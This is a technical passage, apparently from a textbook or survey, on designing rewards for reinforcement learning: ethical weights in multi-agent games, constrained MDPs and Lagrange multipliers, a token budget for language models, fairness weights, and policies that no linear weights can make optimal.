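In the cases so far, only one agent learns, and any others follow fixed rules. When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The designer's target is then a joint policy, with one policy for each agent.

Learners are unlikely to settle on a joint policy if one of them would gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent would gain this way. The designer therefore needs weights that make her target a Nash equilibrium under the weighted rewards.

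### Two robots in one garden

Suppose two delivery robots share the garden from the first section. Each can keep to the path or drive across the beds, which breaks a norm and carries a penalty of w. A robot that crosses alone saves one minute. If both cross, they flatten a track and each save three minutes. The table shows one robot's weighted reward with these invented numbers.

| | Other keeps to the path | Other crosses |
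|---|---|---|
| Keep to the path | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the beds | 1 − w | 3 − w |

At w = 2, a robot that crosses alone gets −1 instead of 0, so it is an equilibrium for both to keep to the path. But if both cross, each gets 1, and a robot that returned to the path would get 0, so crossing together is also an equilibrium. Robots that learn by trial and error may end up in either equilibrium, and both robots earn more by crossing together, which the designer doesn't want.

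When w is above 3, keeping to the path is better whatever the other robot does, so it is a dominant policy and an agent can learn it without predicting the others. A weight just above 1 is enough to make the target an equilibrium, but the weight must exceed 3 for it to be the unique equilibrium.

With a single agent, all policies that are optimal at a given weight have the same weighted value, so a slightly larger weight can break the tie. But equilibria among several agents can have very different values, and they may all remain equilibria at a slightly larger weight.

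### Solving for one agent at a time

*Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2022) extends ethical embedding to several agents. Each agent has its own task reward, but all agents share one ethical weight and receive the same norm penalties and praise for the same actions.

An agent's policy is ethical if, given what the others do, it achieves the highest attainable value on both moral rewards. If every agent's policy is ethical, the joint policy is an ethical equilibrium. The target is a best-ethical equilibrium, in which each agent also gets the highest task value that an ethical policy allows, given the others' behaviour.

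The existence theorem requires a stronger condition than the single-agent version. Each agent must have one policy that, whatever the others do, is best on both moral rewards and has the highest task value of all ethical policies. A large enough weight then makes these policies dominant. As with one agent, the proof relies on there being finitely many deterministic policies.

The designer then computes the weight as follows:

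1. She gives all agents but one arbitrary fixed policies. The other agents are now part of the environment, so the remaining agent faces an ordinary multi-objective MDP. She finds its best policy with the moral rewards ranked above the task, and does the same for every agent. The arbitrary choice does no harm if the condition holds, because each target policy is best against all others.
2. She fixes all agents but one at their target policies and computes the remaining agent's ethical weight with the single-agent method. She repeats this for every agent.
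3. She takes the largest of these weights and adds a small amount.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues show this in a version of the Public Civility Game where garbage can block either agent. The agent on the right needs a weight above 0.7, while the one on the left needs a weight above only 0.49 because its destination is one cell farther away. The delay from using the bin therefore affects its reward one step later, and discounting lowers the threshold to 0.7 × 0.7. With a shared weight of 0.71, two independent Q-learners learned to take the garbage to the bin. This is an easy test, since the agents hardly affect each other.

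### When the other equilibria disappear

The 2022 paper requires every Nash equilibrium under the weighted rewards to be best-ethical, and it proves that a small increase in the weight can ensure this. Suppose the target policies are already dominant at some weight, and consider another equilibrium in which one agent behaves less ethically. Against the same opponents, that agent's target policy scores at least as well as its current policy, because the target is dominant, and it has a higher moral total. Any increase in the weight therefore makes the target policy strictly better, and the agent would switch to it. In the garden, crossing together is still an equilibrium at w = 3, where both choices give 0, but not at w = 3.01.

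The proof starts from a weight at which the target policies are dominant. But the procedure calculates each agent's weight with the others at their targets, so the weight only makes the target an equilibrium. In the garden, the procedure would give a weight of about 1.01. If both robots crossed at that weight, each would get 1.99, and neither would gain by returning to the path.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues close this gap by assuming that whenever the target is an equilibrium, it is also dominant. This means an agent must be hardest to persuade to behave ethically when everyone else already does. They have in mind situations where a few agents can meet the shared moral objective, such as rescuing a child from a pond. The assumption fails in the garden, because crossing is most tempting when the other robot crosses too.

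A later version of the work requires only that at least one dominant equilibrium be best-ethical, and it no longer adds the small amount to the weight. This allows ties like the one at w = 3.

A designer can check whether a weight is too small by fixing the other agents at the policies they would learn without any moral reward, then recomputing each agent's weight. In the garden, this gives the correct threshold of 3. The check does not cover every combination of policies, so it cannot prove that a weight is large enough. No general test is available either, because deciding whether a Markov game has a dominant equilibrium is still an open problem, according to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues.

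### Apples and a donation box

The same researchers later applied the method to an ethical version of the Gathering Game, a standard test for several learners. Two agents collect apples on a grid of 4 by 3 cells, and each needs 10 apples to survive. Apples grow in three of these cells. When one of the three has no apple, it has a 5% chance of growing a new one each step unless an agent is standing on it. If both agents step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Agents can also put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

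The moral value is beneficence, which means acting for the benefit of others. Each agent receives these rewards:

- The task reward is −1 for every step with fewer than 10 apples, 1 for picking an apple and −1 for donating one.
- The norm penalty is −1 for taking from the box with 10 or more apples already in hand.
- The praise is 0.7 for donating with more than 10 apples in hand, provided the box is not full.

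Suppose an agent has apples to spare, the box has room and no apple is nearby. With an ethical weight of w, donating gives an immediate reward of 0.7w − 1 and waiting gives 0, so w must exceed 10/7 (about 1.43). The full calculation gives higher thresholds, presumably because an agent that stops to donate may lose the next apple to its competitor. With a box for five apples, the less efficient agent needs a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one 1.6, so the shared weight is 2.6. The shared weight is 2.2 with a box for one apple and 1.9 with a box for 15.

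The researchers reduced the number of states from more than five million to 18,432 by recording only whether an agent had no apples, too few, exactly enough or more than enough, and by simplifying the contents of the box similarly. Computing the weight with optimistic linear support took an hour per box size, and training took another 24 hours.

### Survival and inequality

Two independent Q-learners trained for 60,000 episodes with each box. The table shows averages over 50 test runs of 400 steps. The Gini ratio measures inequality, and with two agents it equals the difference between their apple counts divided by their combined count.

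| Training | Less efficient agent | More efficient agent | Left in the box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moral rewards | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

With the moral rewards, both agents survived in every run. The more efficient agent collected enough for itself and then donated its surplus. The other agent took apples from the box until it had enough, and then sometimes donated too.

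The largest box gives the most equal result but leaves both agents with fewer apples than the smallest box does. The more efficient agent has 12.9 fewer and the less efficient one 3.1 fewer, while the box holds 13.9 more, which nobody uses. Agents earn reward for every donation until the box is full, whether or not anybody needs the apple, so most of the fall in inequality comes from apples sitting unused in the box.

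The game does not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose both agents stand on the same cell, one step from two apples. The less efficient agent should go for whichever apple the other leaves, because it would lose a contest for the same one. Its best move depends on the other agent's policy, so it has no dominant policy. The researchers argue informally that the game has a dominant equilibrium, but their payoff table covers only immediate rewards in a state with no apples nearby.

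The two moral rewards also conflict. An agent with enough apples can take one from the box and donate it again for more praise. The policy that earns the most praise therefore breaks the norm, so no policy is best on both moral rewards. At the published values, the agent doesn't benefit from doing this, because it loses 1 by taking the apple and gains only 0.7 by donating it again.

Under the published rules, praise of 2.34 would change the equilibria, although the researchers state that it would not and that the scale of the praise does not matter. With their discount factor of 0.8, donating the apple one step after taking it would be worth 0.8 × 2.34, or about 1.87, in praise. This is more than the penalty of 1, so the policy with the highest moral total would keep moving apples in and out of the box. Any praise above 1.25 has this effect.

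The Q-learners' good behaviour is therefore an experimental result in this game, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Estimating the weight with deep learning

In *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) list the assumptions that limit the exact method to small problems. Every agent must see the whole environment and have a best policy that does not depend on the other agents, and the learning algorithm must be guaranteed to converge. They know of no deep learning method with this guarantee, so they accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy.

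In 2025, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, developed this into a search for the weight:

1. Neural-network agents learn a reference joint policy, with the moral reward ranked above the task.
2. The designer picks the weight in the middle of a range, here from 0 to 10, and trains new agents on the weighted reward.
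3. If the agents' summed moral return is within 4 of the reference, she keeps the lower half of the range. Otherwise, she keeps the upper half.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until the range is no wider than 0.2, then uses its upper end.

The search took six training runs per environment, compared with a hundred trials for each combination of norms in Pac-Man. Each run took about 70 million steps on average, and learning the reference policy took 80 million. Halving the range works only when there is a single weight to choose and every value above some threshold succeeds. The designer also has to set the initial upper end above that threshold. The pseudocode in *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) never tests the upper end. If every trial fails, it returns 10 without having trained any agents at that weight.

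The test environment is a larger Gathering Game with more than 10⁶⁴ states and five agents, each of which needs 40 apples. Efficient agents have an 85% chance of picking up an apple, and inefficient ones have a 15% chance. After the search, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained new agents that learned independently and tested them in 2,000 runs.

| Efficient agents | Weight | All survive, no moral reward | All survive, reference policy | All survive, new agents |
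|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | about 1.72 | 66% | 99% | 98% |

Weights of 5 or more lowered the task return and hardly improved the moral return, so searching for a small weight was worthwhile here.

The survival rates don't show how long the inefficient agent takes to reach safety. With four efficient agents, its task return is −7.9 under the reference policy but −18.1 with the new agents. It loses 1 for every step with fewer than 40 apples, so the drop probably means that it reaches safety later. The search cannot detect such a delay because it uses only moral returns. It also sums these returns across agents, so one agent's extra donations can offset another's misconduct.

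### Which equilibrium the learners reach

The 2025 definition of an ethical environment requires only that at least one Nash equilibrium be best-ethical. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also say that the reference policy should have a higher weighted return than any other equilibrium, but they do not search for other equilibria. They train agents once at each weight and examine the joint policy the agents happen to reach.

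In the garden, robots trained at any weight between 1 and 3 may learn either to keep to the path or to cross together. If they happened to keep to the path in every such trial, the search would return a weight just above 1, but another pair could still learn to cross at that weight. This matters because Mayoral-Macau and colleagues design environments for agents that other people will train, with learning algorithms the designer does not know.

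Their final test addresses part of this concern. The agents used in the search shared information during training, but the new agents learned separately and still behaved ethically. However, both groups used versions of proximal policy optimisation, and the paper reports only one learned joint policy per environment. A more demanding test would repeat the training many times with different algorithms. It would also start some runs with agents that have already learned to ignore the donation box, since they are the most likely to stay in an unethical equilibrium if there is one.

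## Constraints that only a mixture of policies can meet

Ranking a norm above the task makes the agent break the norm as little as it can. A designer may instead tolerate an undesirable effect as long as it stays within a limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network that should deliver as much data as possible within an energy budget.

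The usual model for such problems is the constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The designer looks for a policy π that solves

maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ d

where V_R is the expected discounted reward, V_C is the expected discounted cost and d is the limit. Costs are positive numbers here, so a norm value of −2 is a cost of 2. With several costs, each has its own limit.

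### A linear programme over visits

As with ranked objectives, the problem becomes linear if the unknowns are visits. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The designer then solves:

maximise Σ R(s, a) μ(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s′, a′) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ C(s, a) μ(s, a) ≤ d,

μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

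Here R and C are the reward and cost of a step, ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P gives the transition probabilities. The equations keep the visits consistent, since the agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there on the previous step. Dividing μ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the policy's probability of taking a in s.

Without the limit, the corners of the feasible region correspond to deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy is optimal. The limit cuts off part of the region and creates new corners on the edges between the old ones. Policies at neighbouring old corners differ in one state, so a policy at a new corner may have to randomise in that state. The lecture text *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that with L limits, the optimal policy randomises in up to L states.

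### Two policies and a limit of 2

Suppose an agent has two deterministic policies, and its expected cost can be at most 2. Policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, which exceeds the limit, and policy B earns 4 at no cost. If the agent follows A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is 4p, so p can be at most 1/2. The best policy is therefore an equal mixture of A and B, with an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 2.

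Now suppose the designer tries to obtain this mixture with a weight λ on the cost. The last three columns show the weighted values.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal mixture | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent chooses A when the weight is below 1.5 and B when it is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, A, B and every mixture of them tie. The equal mixture's weighted value is always the average of A's and B's, so no weight can make it the only optimum or give it a positive margin over both.

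The agent cannot even work out from the weight which mixture the designer wants. It should follow A a quarter of the time if the limit is 1 and three quarters of the time if it is 3, but the weight is 1.5 in both cases. The weight is the amount by which the best reward increases when the limit is raised by 1.

The same thing happens in the garden if the designer allows a norm cost of 1. An equal mixture of the edge route and the detour has a task value of 6, while the corner route, the policy that no weight makes optimal, has a task value of only 5.

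Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, study limits on the probabilities of reaching goals. In their example, three actions reach two goals with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). If the designer requires a probability of at least 0.55 for the first goal and wants to reach the second as often as possible, the agent has to choose the first and third actions with equal probability, which gives (0.55, 0.25). For goals in temporal logic, like the merchant's norms, they show that the agent may need memory as well as randomness. Their method still finds a suitable policy by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

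### Two ways to mix

The agent can toss a coin at the start of each episode and follow either A or B until the episode ends. Half of its episodes then cost 4, twice the limit. If A and B differ in only one state, the agent can instead randomise each time it reaches that state.

The right probability in that state is usually not 1/2. Suppose the agent reaches the state 6 times under A and 2 times under B, in expected discounted visits. For a mixture with share b of A, it should take A's action with probability

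q = 6b / (6b + 2(1 − b))

which is 0.75 for b = 1/2. Luo and Pappas derive this formula for average costs, and the same argument works with discounting. If the agent took A's action half the time, the share of A would be only a quarter, so it would earn 5.5 instead of 7.

### The multiplier

In constrained optimisation, the weight on a cost is called a Lagrange multiplier. The designer subtracts λ times the excess over the limit from the reward and lets the agent maximise the result:

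D(λ) = max over π of V_R(π) − λ(V_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, λd is constant, so computing D(λ) means solving an ordinary MDP with a scalarised reward. D(λ) is at least the best reward achievable within the limit, because a policy that respects the limit keeps its reward and may gain a bonus for staying below the limit. The designer looks for the λ ≥ 0 that minimises D(λ).

In the example, D(λ) is the larger of 10 − 2λ for A and 4 + 2λ for B. These lines cross at λ = 1.5, where D equals 7, the reward of the best mixture. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that under suitable conditions the two linear programmes that give these values have the same optimal value.

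The multiplier therefore gives the right value but not necessarily the right policy. D is the maximum of a set of straight lines, one for each deterministic policy, and its lowest point is typically a corner where lines cross. The policies whose lines cross there are tied, which explains the tie in the example.

If the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, a large enough weight avoids the tie. With a limit of 0, D(λ) is the larger of 10 − 4λ and 4, so it is flat from 1.5 on. Any λ above 1.5 makes B the only optimum, just as a finite weight was enough for the strict norms of the Public Civility Game. A weight also suffices if the limit equals the cost of a deterministic policy on the hull. In the garden, a limit of 2 selects the edge route, and any weight between 1/3 and 2 makes it optimal.

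Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the tie includes every policy. A robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. An optimal policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at each location.

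If the weights on the two regions are both below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, the most the rules allow. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the robot stays in that region forever. If both weights are 1, the robot earns the same reward everywhere, so any behaviour is optimal.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The designer rarely knows the multiplier in advance, so many algorithms adjust it after each round of training:

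λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

λ rises if the last policy exceeded the cost limit and falls if it stayed under the limit. The step size η determines how quickly λ changes.

Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0 and the agent finds an optimal policy in every round. It chooses A in the first eight rounds, while λ rises to 1.4 in steps of 0.2. The next step takes λ to 1.6, so the agent switches to B, which brings λ back to 1.4. The agent then keeps alternating between A and B. Its average reward approaches 7 and its average cost approaches 2, as the designer wanted. But whenever she stops the training, she is left with either A, whose cost is twice the limit, or B, which earns 4. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1.5 but doesn't change either policy.

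Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the updates continue, the agent's long-run averages satisfy the limits with probability one, and its expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. The theorem applies to the whole run, not to the policy of any single round.

Practical algorithms usually change the policy gradually instead of solving each round completely, which can make matters worse. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses a simple problem in which small simultaneous steps make the two variables circle the solution and drift outwards. In one dimension, with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step and is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps.

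### Averaging and memory

One solution is to store the policy from every round and draw one at random for each episode. In the example, this approaches the equal mixture as the influence of the early rounds fades. Lu and colleagues object that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that a single draw may violate the limit badly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of neural networks cannot replace this method, because it does not average the policies.

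Their own method adds the multiplier λ to the agent's state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every value of λ. After deployment, it keeps updating λ, which tracks how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. The monitoring robot therefore stays in a region until it has made up the time it owes there, then leaves.

A policy can also use memory instead of randomness. A robot that repeats the cycle base, first region, first region, base, second region, second region spends exactly a third of its time in each place. It needs to remember which step of the cycle it is on, because its location alone doesn't determine its next move.

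Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested their method with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. In the smaller example, an algorithm that gradually relearned its policy took about 8,000 rounds to switch after the multiplier crossed 1. An agent that has already learned a response to every multiplier avoids this delay, but it can still exceed a limit for a while because the guarantee covers only the long-run average.

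*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) enlarges the state and penalizes episodes that exceed a limit. When the penalty is above a stated finite value, every optimal policy satisfies the limit on average. However, the penalty can make the agent too cautious. For example, if A has a cost of 4 in every episode, a large enough penalty makes the agent always choose B, even though the original problem allowed a mixture with a value of 7.

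### Breaking the tie

Another approach changes the objective so that the mixture is the only optimum. An entropy bonus, for instance, rewards the agent for choosing at random. If the agent makes a single choice between A and B, and τ is the size of the bonus, it chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(6 − 4λ)/τ))

At λ = 1.5 this is exactly 1/2. Other limits now need slightly different weights. With τ = 0.1, a limit of 1 requires λ ≈ 1.527 and a limit of 3 requires λ ≈ 1.473. Setting λ just 0.03 too high reduces the share of A from 50% to 23%. A larger bonus makes the policy less sensitive to λ but distorts the agent's other choices more. A limit of 0 cannot be met, because the probability of A is always positive.

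Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use an entropy bonus to prove that the final policy of training comes close to the optimum. Unlike most earlier proofs, theirs does not assume that the agent can start in every state. Given a good initial policy, their fastest method with a single policy update per round has a bound on the updates needed to reach an error of ε that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 11.

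Their augmented Lagrangian method instead adds a penalty on the square of the excess cost. At λ = 1.5, the equal mixture still scores 7, but A, B and all other mixtures now score less. The bound for this method grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error ε multiplies the bound by 64. Both bounds are for the worst case, so they don't show which method is faster in practice.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed weight and applies a penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit. In the example, with a weight of 2 on the excess, A scores 10 − 2 × 2 = 6, B scores 4 and the equal mixture scores 7. Any weight above 1.5 makes the equal mixture the only optimum.

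A finite weight can therefore produce the mixture, but only if the designer gives up the weighted sum. The squared and one-sided penalties both depend on the policy's average cost, so the designer cannot calculate them from a single step and include them in an ordinary reward. The learning algorithm has to estimate the average cost and adjust the reward as the policy changes.

### A token budget for a language model

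Language models that reason step by step often write far more than they need to. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the average length of an answer as a cost and set a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch of answers, the multiplier rises if the average length exceeds the budget and falls otherwise.

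A penalty proportional to length pushed the model towards extremely short answers, because it could always raise its score by writing less. Liu and colleagues therefore penalize only the tokens beyond the budget. They also cap the multiplier so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of about 4,000, the cap is about 1.

Two models with 1.5 billion parameters each were trained and tested on four mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly on the first attempt.

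| Model | Budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 2,000 | 51.06 | 50.28 | 5,176 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 1,500 | 46.71 | 44.63 | 9,940 | 2,914 |

The first model uses 52% fewer tokens and loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. The second uses 71% fewer and loses about two.

Both models exceeded their budgets in the tests. Each budget limited the average answer length over the training questions, with answers cut off at about 4,000 tokens, whereas the tests allowed 32,000. The first model averaged 3,976 tokens on AIME2024, the benchmark with the longest answers, and 1,556 on MATH, the one with the shortest. A designer who needs a limit to hold when the model is used has to train it on questions like those it will receive.

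Liu and colleagues prove that penalizing only the excess lowers the best achievable accuracy by at most the budget divided by the maximum length. At these settings the bound is about 50 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee. They call the bound conservative, and the measured losses are far smaller.

### Weights for the worst-off objective

Park and colleagues define fairness as making the lowest objective value as high as possible, and show that the weights for this target can be found by convex minimisation. The lowest of several values equals their smallest weighted average, since all the weight can go to the lowest one. The designer can therefore look for the weights, summing to 1, that minimise the highest weighted value any policy can achieve.

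In the earlier example with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the best weighted reward per step is the largest of 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1, where w is the weight on the first objective. It is lowest at w = 1/2, where the first two actions tie at 1.5. If the third action gave (2, 2), it would be the only optimal action for any w between 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent would not have to randomise.

Park and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which makes the best policy unique for each set of weights but slightly lowers the reward. With a bonus of size 0.1, the agent takes each of the first two actions 49.8% of the time, and each objective gets a reward of 1.498 per step. With a bonus of size 1, the agent takes the poor third action 23% of the time, and each objective gets only 1.38 per step.

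*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument for randomising to other concave measures of fairness, which favour balanced outcomes. A mixture of deterministic policies can be fairer than any one of them.

Park and colleagues also find the weights without a model of the environment. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weights. It chooses each adjustment by trying several slightly different weight vectors and fitting a linear function to the resulting values.

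In a simulated road junction with four directions, each objective is the negative of the waiting time on one road, and more cars arrive from the north and south. The algorithm settled on average weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. The worst-off road had a return of −1,455, compared with −2,397 for a standard learner that weighted all roads equally. When Park and colleagues kept the weights equal in their algorithm, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again, so the improvement came at least partly from the weights.

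## Policies that no weights can make optimal

Meeting a cost limit can require a mixture of policies, which weights can make optimal only by making the policies in it tie. Some deterministic policies can't be made optimal even as a tie. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to one of three sites. The first yields only one mineral, the second yields only another, and the third yields both, but less of each. The owner prefers the third, perhaps because it suits clients with different interests. With invented amounts, the sites have the value vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

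None of the three sites dominates another, yet the third is never optimal for positive weights. With weights w₁ and w₂, it scores 4(w₁ + w₂), while the other two score 10w₁ and 10w₂. The better of those two scores at least their average, 5(w₁ + w₂), so the third site scores at least w₁ + w₂ less. If the weights sum to 1, the gap is smallest at (0.5, 0.5), where the third site scores 4 and the other two score 5.

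The weights (−1, −1) do make the third site optimal, with a score of −8 against −10. But they penalize all mining, so the agent would choose not to mine if it had that option.

Researchers call a policy like this unsupported, meaning it is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies but not on the convex hull. The garden's corner route is another example.

### Whether the designer allows randomising

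If the owner tosses a coin to choose between the first two sites, the expected yield is (5, 5), which is better than the third site's (4, 4) on both minerals. An owner who accepts the coin toss loses nothing by giving up the third site.

Some designers cannot accept a policy chosen by coin toss. Roijers and colleagues consider it inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment this way, and Grand-Clément adds that such a policy is hard to explain to the people who have to carry it out. The average return may also be the wrong measure. Each toss yields ten units of one mineral and none of the other, which does not help an owner who has to supply both clients every time.

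If the agent chooses a site again at every step, it can alternate instead of randomising. Alternating between the first two sites gives a discounted return of 10/(1 − γ²) on one mineral and 10γ/(1 − γ²) on the other, whereas staying at the third gives 4/(1 − γ) on each. Alternating is better on both when γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, alternating gives (52.6, 47.4) and staying gives (40, 40).

### When weights are enough

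If policies can be randomised, the value vectors they can achieve in a finite MDP form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Every Pareto-optimal policy is therefore optimal for some strictly positive weights.

To see why, take a Pareto-optimal value vector v\* and consider only the achievable vectors v that are at least as good on every objective. Among these, maximise the sum of the entries. No v can have a higher sum than v\*, because it would then beat v\* on one objective without losing on another. So v\* solves this linear programme. As with the cost limits in the last section, each condition vᵢ ≥ vᵢ\* has a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and the theory of linear programming guarantees multipliers for which v\* also maximises

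Σ vᵢ + Σ λᵢ(vᵢ − vᵢ\*)

over all achievable vectors. Apart from a constant, this is a weighted sum with weight 1 + λᵢ on objective i, so every weight is at least 1.

The flat sides matter here too. No strictly positive weights make the topmost point of the earlier disc optimal.

The theorem does not cover the third site, because that site is no longer Pareto-optimal once the coin toss is allowed. It also guarantees only that a policy is optimal, possibly tied with others. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a designer needs the whole Pareto front only if she insists on deterministic policies and her preferences are not a weighted sum of the objectives. Otherwise, the policies on the hull, or mixtures of neighbouring ones, are enough.

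### Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure is the standard test for unsupported policies. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid with 11 rows and 10 columns and moves one cell at a time. Each column has one treasure on the sea floor, and deeper treasures are worth more. The submarine gets a reward of −1 for every step. Reaching a treasure gives a reward equal to its value and ends the episode.

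The ten treasures are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124, and the shortest routes to them take between 1 and 19 steps. All ten routes are Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies. Now give treasure a weight of 1 and time a weight of w, without discounting. A route to one of the middle treasures has to beat both the route to the nearest treasure, worth 1, and the route to the deepest, worth 124. The threshold formula gives these limits:

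| Treasure | Steps | Beats the deepest if w is above | Beats the nearest if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 9.9 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 9 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 13 | 16.7 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 14 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 25 | 4.6 |

No value of w works for any row. The optimal policy sends the submarine to the deepest treasure when w is below about 6.8 and to the nearest when w is above that, so it collects only two of the ten treasures, whatever the value of w.

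Learning experiments support this. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found that agents trained with linear weights ended up at the two extremes. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, had already shown fundamental limits to using scalarisation to find Pareto-optimal policies, and argued for systems that produce a set of policies approximating the whole front.

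A mixture does well here on average. If the submarine goes for the deepest treasure in 40% of its dives and the nearest in the rest, it averages about 50 in treasure and about 8 steps per dive, whereas reaching the treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps. But 60% of the dives bring back a treasure worth 1.

The share of Deep Sea Treasure solutions that no weights can make optimal depends on the map and the objectives. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a redesigned map on which each treasure is optimal for about a tenth of the weights. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) adds fuel as a third objective, which gives a Pareto front of 25 solutions. Nine of these lie inside the convex hull, so no weights make them optimal. That is about a third of the front, compared with four fifths in the original two-objective problem.

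The discount factor also affects which policies weights can make optimal. At γ = 0.8, the deepest treasure has a discounted value of only 124 × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 2.2 at the start, while the treasure worth 16 has a discounted value of 2.7. Any w between about 0.15 and 0.5 then makes the treasure worth 16 optimal. A designer could change the discount factor to make a target policy optimal when weights alone can't, but this would also change how the agent values everything else that happens late.

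### A different reward for the same target

Weights fail here because they can only rescale the rewards the designer already has. A designer who can write a new reward can make any deterministic policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the current state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a simple construction, with a reward of 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action.

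This reward specifies what to do in every state, so the designer must have solved the problem already. Smaller changes can also work. In Deep Sea Treasure with w = 1, raising the reward for one treasure from 50 to 120 is enough, because that treasure then scores 120 − 14 = 106 and the deepest one scores 124 − 19 = 105. However, the reward no longer matches what the treasure is worth. If a new passage shortened the route to the deepest treasure by two steps, the submarine would go there again.

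### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Any weighted sum of Markov rewards is also a Markov reward, so if no Markov reward can express a task, no choice of weights can either. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such tasks exist. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

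Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. Suppose the agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first room, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the second. Write V₁₂ for the value of taking action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. Over one visit to each room,

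V₁₂ + V₂₁ = (x₁ + γy₂) + (x₂ + γy₁) = (x₁ + γy₁) + (x₂ + γy₂) = V₁₁ + V₂₂

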